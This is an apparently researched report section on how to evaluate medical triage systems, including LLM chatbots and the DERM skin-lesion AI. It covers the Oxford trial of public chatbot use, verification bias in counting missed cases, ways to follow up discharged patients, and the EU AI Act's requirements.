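Fixed capacity suits a clinic with a set number of tests that it will use in full. It gives no credit for finding a patient just outside the limit, which is a mistake if the clinic could add appointments or put that patient on a waiting list. It also treats all cases as equally urgent, so it would be a poor fit for the Moorfields clinic, where some patients can wait months and others may lose their sight. Which system scores higher can also depend on the limit. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people are cases, and one system finds 60 of them in its top 5% and 80 in its top 10%, while another finds 50 and 100. The first is better for a clinic that can test 500 people, and the second for one that can test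 1,000. Reporting the number of cases found at several capacities would let each clinic look up the result for its own.

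## Live use: what patients do with the advice, and who is followed up

The scoring rules in the earlier sections assume that somebody acts on a system's answer and that the evaluator knows what each patient needed. In live use, patients may misunderstand or ignore the advice, and a service may never learn what happened to the people it sent home.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use a chatbot's advice. In this randomised trial, run from the University of Oxford, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios. They chose among self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level of care for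 each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People with a chatbot could talk to it for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it to choose the level of care itself.

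| Who chose | Correct level of care |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.7% |
| Command R+ alone | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 alone | 48.8% |
| Participants, all four groups | 43.0% |

People who used a chatbot chose the correct level of care no more often than the control group. They were worse at naming a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. GPT-4o and Command R+ clearly did better alone than with users, but the smaller gap for Llama 3 could be due to chance.

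Participants in all four groups tended to choose too little care, and the chatbots did little to correct this. A randomly chosen answer from the GPT-4o group would be more urgent than one from the control group 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. With three models to compare, chance could explain a difference that small.

Information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the chatbot and when they used its replies. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of its users' final answers included a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with incomplete information, then added more symptoms later in 7 of those 16.

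In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first user left this detail out, but a doctor would have asked about it. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* similarly attributes the trial's results to both the users and the models.

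The problem did not appear when the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. In these simulations, 57.3% of the choices were correct, about the same as for the models alone. The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better, real users did only about 3 points better. This weakens the case for relying on benchmarks such as *TeleMedBench*, which simulates consultations.

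The trial is limited because participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more careful. The data are also from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might ask about the headache's onset without prompting, but only another test with people would show whether users then make better choices.

### Scoring the model, the user or the service

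The Oxford trial produced two accuracy figures for GPT-4o because it scored both the model and the people using it. An evaluator can also score the whole service, including the staff who receive the patient. Suppose a chatbot tells 95 of 100 people with emergencies to go to hospital. Of those 95, 76 go, as do 2 of the other 5, so 78 arrive. The emergency department then mistakenly sends 4 of them home. Under-triage is 5% for the chatbot, 22% for the chatbot and its users, and 26% for the whole service.

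What to measure depends on the decision being made. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs the model's own error rate, which the single-message test of ChatGPT Health estimated. A health authority deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public needs to know where people go after using it. A hospital also needs to know how the extra or missing patients affect everyone else, which is why the TriageGO evaluation measured length of stay.

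A triage model that performs well may not improve the service that uses it. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues examined 24 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) before and after they introduced an AI system for sorting suspected skin cancers. They measured the share of patients with suspected cancer who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. This share fell at some trusts and rose at others, with no consistent improvement overall. Installing the system was not enough to shorten waits reliably, but waits also depend on staffing and demand, so the result does not show that the system sorted patients badly.

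### Why missed cases disappear

A patient the system refers usually gets an examination and a diagnosis. If the patient was healthy, the service learns that the referral was unneeded. A patient the system sends home may never see a clinician about the problem again, or may go to a different hospital when it gets worse. The service therefore sees most of its over-triage and little of its under-triage. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

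Suppose 1,000 people use a referral system and 100 of them have the disease. The system refers 300 people, 80 of whom are ill, and sends home 700, 20 of whom are ill. Every referred patient gets a diagnosis. Only 35 of those sent home return to the same hospital, where doctors find that 5 are ill and 30 are healthy. The evaluator can either leave out the 665 people who never returned or assume they were healthy.

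| | True rate | Leaving out unchecked patients | Assuming they were healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage by need | 20/100 = 20% | 5/85 = 6% | 5/85 = 6% |
| Over-triage by need | 220/900 = 24% | 220/250 = 88% | 220/915 = 24% |
| Under-triage by decision | 20/700 = 3% | 5/35 = 14% | 5/700 = 0.7% |
| Over-triage by decision | 220/300 = 73% | 73% | 73% |

Both methods make the system appear to miss 6% of ill patients when it actually misses 20%. Leaving out the unchecked patients also makes over-triage by need look more than three times as high as it is, because most of the healthy people the system correctly sent home drop out of the calculation. Only over-triage by decision is right in every column, because it uses only the referred patients. A developer who saw the middle column might conclude that the system was far too cautious and raise its referral threshold, which would make it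 miss even more ill patients.

### The children who reached the trauma centre in Granada

A study of human triage shows the same problem in a hospital registry. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* (Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita, 2026) covers 94 children with major trauma in the intensive care unit of Granada province's reference centre between 2016 and 2025. It counts a child as under-triaged if the ambulance went elsewhere first although the centre was within 30 minutes, or if the child arrived there by transfer more than two hours after the injury. By this definition, 22 of the 94 (23.4%) were under-triaged, and all 22 had first gone to a nearer hospital or health centre.

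All of those children eventually reached the trauma centre. The registry omits children who died on the way or in another emergency department, and those whom another hospital treated and kept. These missing children may include the worst cases of under-triage. If there were 20 of them and all met the definition of under-triage, the rate would be 42 of 114, or 37%. If none did, perhaps because they were injured in remote areas, it would be 22 of 114, or 19%. Abril-Molina and colleagues warn against treating 23.4% as a rate for the province or comparing it with the 5% target.

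The study also offers little reassurance about harm, since any child who died because of a wrong first destination would be among those missing. Among the children included, a good recovery was about as common in those who were under-triaged (77.3%) as in the others (80.6%). The researchers also measured hospital stays from arrival at the trauma centre, which leaves out the hours that under-triaged children spent elsewhere.

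### How to find the missed cases

A service can link its records to those of other organisations. For Granada, this would mean matching ambulance records with admissions to every hospital in the province and with death certificates. A skin-cancer service could match everyone it discharged with the national cancer registry. Linkage covers all patients at little cost per person and finds those who sought care elsewhere. It cannot find an illness that nobody diagnosed, and it loses people who move abroad or whose records do not match.

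A service can also examine a random sample of the people it did not refer. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose it examines 140 of the 700 who went home and finds 4 who are ill. Each person in the sample represents five who went home, so the service estimates that it missed 20 patients and that its under-triage rate by need is 20%, which matches the true rate. The sample has to be random because people who return on their own are more likely to be ill. It also has to be large, because finding 4 ill people among 140 is compatible with a true under-triage rate from about 6% to 39%.

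The service can learn more from the same number of examinations by examining a larger share of the patients who fell just short of the referral threshold. It might examine half of those patients and a tenth of the rest, then count each missed case in the first group as 2 and each in the second as 10. This works only if the service sets the proportions in advance and selects patients at random within each group.

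Either method needs a follow-up period that starts at the triage decision and is the same length for every patient. Otherwise, patients who joined the study early have more time for a missed disease to appear. The right length depends on the disease, because a missed heart attack usually becomes apparent within days, while a missed melanoma may go unnoticed for months. If the period is too short, patients with slow diseases are counted as correctly discharged, and if it is too long, diseases that began after the decision are counted as misses.

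### Skin-cancer triage in the NHS

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, already sends some patients home without a dermatologist's review. After a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected skin cancer, DERM analyses a magnified photograph of the lesion. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it flags possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. When a lesion resembles more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious, which builds in some over-triage.

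NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) reviews the evidence. Two studies by Marsden and colleagues, DERM-003 and DERM-005, compared the system with dermatologists' assessments, both in person and from photographs. Thomas and colleagues studied its use at two NHS trusts. The table converts their results into rates by need, counting only cancers as needing referral.

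| Study | Who decided | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM | 4.0% | 55.0% |
| | Dermatologists in person | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| DERM-005 | DERM | 6.0% | 26.7% |
| | Dermatologists using photographs | 3.0% | 28.1% |
| Thomas and colleagues | DERM | 0–4% | 27–30% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, though neither comparison was designed to show they are equally good. Over-triage varies much more. The company's economic model assumes a rate of 58%, based on performance in real services.

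The under-triage figures depend on what happened to lesions that nobody biopsied. In DERM-003, one dermatologist decided whether such a lesion was cancer, so a cancer that looked harmless to both DERM and that dermatologist would count as a correct discharge. The company's data from live services cover 85,955 lesions, but the 97% sensitivity is based on only the 27,747 (32%) that came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had usable final outcomes. NICE's discussion of these figures doesn't mention any check of discharged patients against cancer registries.

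Publicity for DERM has used a more flattering measure, negative predictive value. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, gives 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists in person, equivalent to under-triage by decision of 0.2% and 1.1%. But according to Skin Analytics, only 835 of the 33,693 lesions in the analysis were melanomas, so a tool that discharged everyone would have a negative predictive value of 97.5% for melanoma. The company also says the comparison with dermatologists drew on a review of published studies. If cancers were more common in those studies, the dermatologists' figure would be lower even if they were as accurate as DERM.

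A clinician check of DERM's discharges catches some missed cancers but adds many unneeded reviews. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the clinician overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. NICE cites an estimate that such a check could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. If both figures apply to the same service, and 6% of lesions are cancers, as among urgent referrals in general, the check would send roughly 150 to 190 more harmless lesions for further assessment for each extra cancer it found. That could still be worthwhile, because the next step is often a remote review costing £8.20, not an operation.

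NICE allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while its maker, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. In the meantime, a clinician must review results for people with black or brown skin, who are rare in the existing studies. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says the company's platform automatically sends such patients to a clinician if DERM would have discharged them, which applies to about 2% to 4% of patients. This protects them, but because they are not a random sample, their reviews cannot show how often DERM misses cancer in everyone else. In March 2026, NICE updated its description of the evidence it needs and left the recommendations unchanged.

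For DERM, linking records would be more practical than checking discharges at random. Suppose 10,000 lesions include 600 cancers, and DERM finds 97% of the cancers and discharges 73% of the harmless lesions. It would discharge about 6,880 lesions, 18 of them cancers. A random sample of 1,000 discharges would contain two or three cancers on average, too few for a useful estimate. Linkage could cover all 6,880. It might also help show how missed cancers affect patients, on which an evaluation summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, found limited data.

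### Follow-up calls and random audits in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, contacts patients after their visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits there. About half the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes in the background and warned them of possible errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

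In the study, clinicians left out patient education and a follow-up plan less often when they had the tool. Although the tool does not triage patients, this is relevant to missed referrals because a patient without a plan may never reach the next service. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Such calls can reach patients who were never referred, whom most referral services do not follow up. They are still a weak test for omissions, because someone with early cancer or high blood pressure may feel well.

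Penda had also audited 100 randomly selected cases from an earlier version of the tool. Its reviewers could assess 99 and judged none of the advice unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice of up to about 3%. The audit compared the clinician's notes before and after the advice, so it could show whether the clinician had acted on it. It did not establish whether patients later turned out to need care that neither the clinician nor the tool had suggested.

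### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will soon regulate many of these systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (Annex III, point 5(d), reproduced in *AI Act Documents*). Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and registration, among others.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

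The law firm Osborne Clarke's article *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) describes how the European Commission proposes to interpret the high-risk AI categories. Software that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could also be high-risk, but software for managing appointments is not. A triage tool that is also a medical device has to satisfy both the AI rules and the medical device rules. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding.

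Regulators would classify a system by its intended purpose, judging this from its marketing, terms of use and technical documents. A company selling a general health chatbot may therefore have to explicitly rule out emergency triage to stay outside point 5(d). A tool like DERM, which sorts urgent referrals but not emergency ones, would fit more naturally under the rules for medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to state the accuracy and the measures they used in the instructions. The Act does not prescribe a metric for triage, set a maximum for under-triage or over-triage, or specify which denominator to use, so the maker of a skin-cancer tool could report either a sensitivity of 97% or a negative predictive value of 99.8%. Providers must also monitor their systems in use, but the Act does not specifically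 require them to find out what happened to patients who were not referred.
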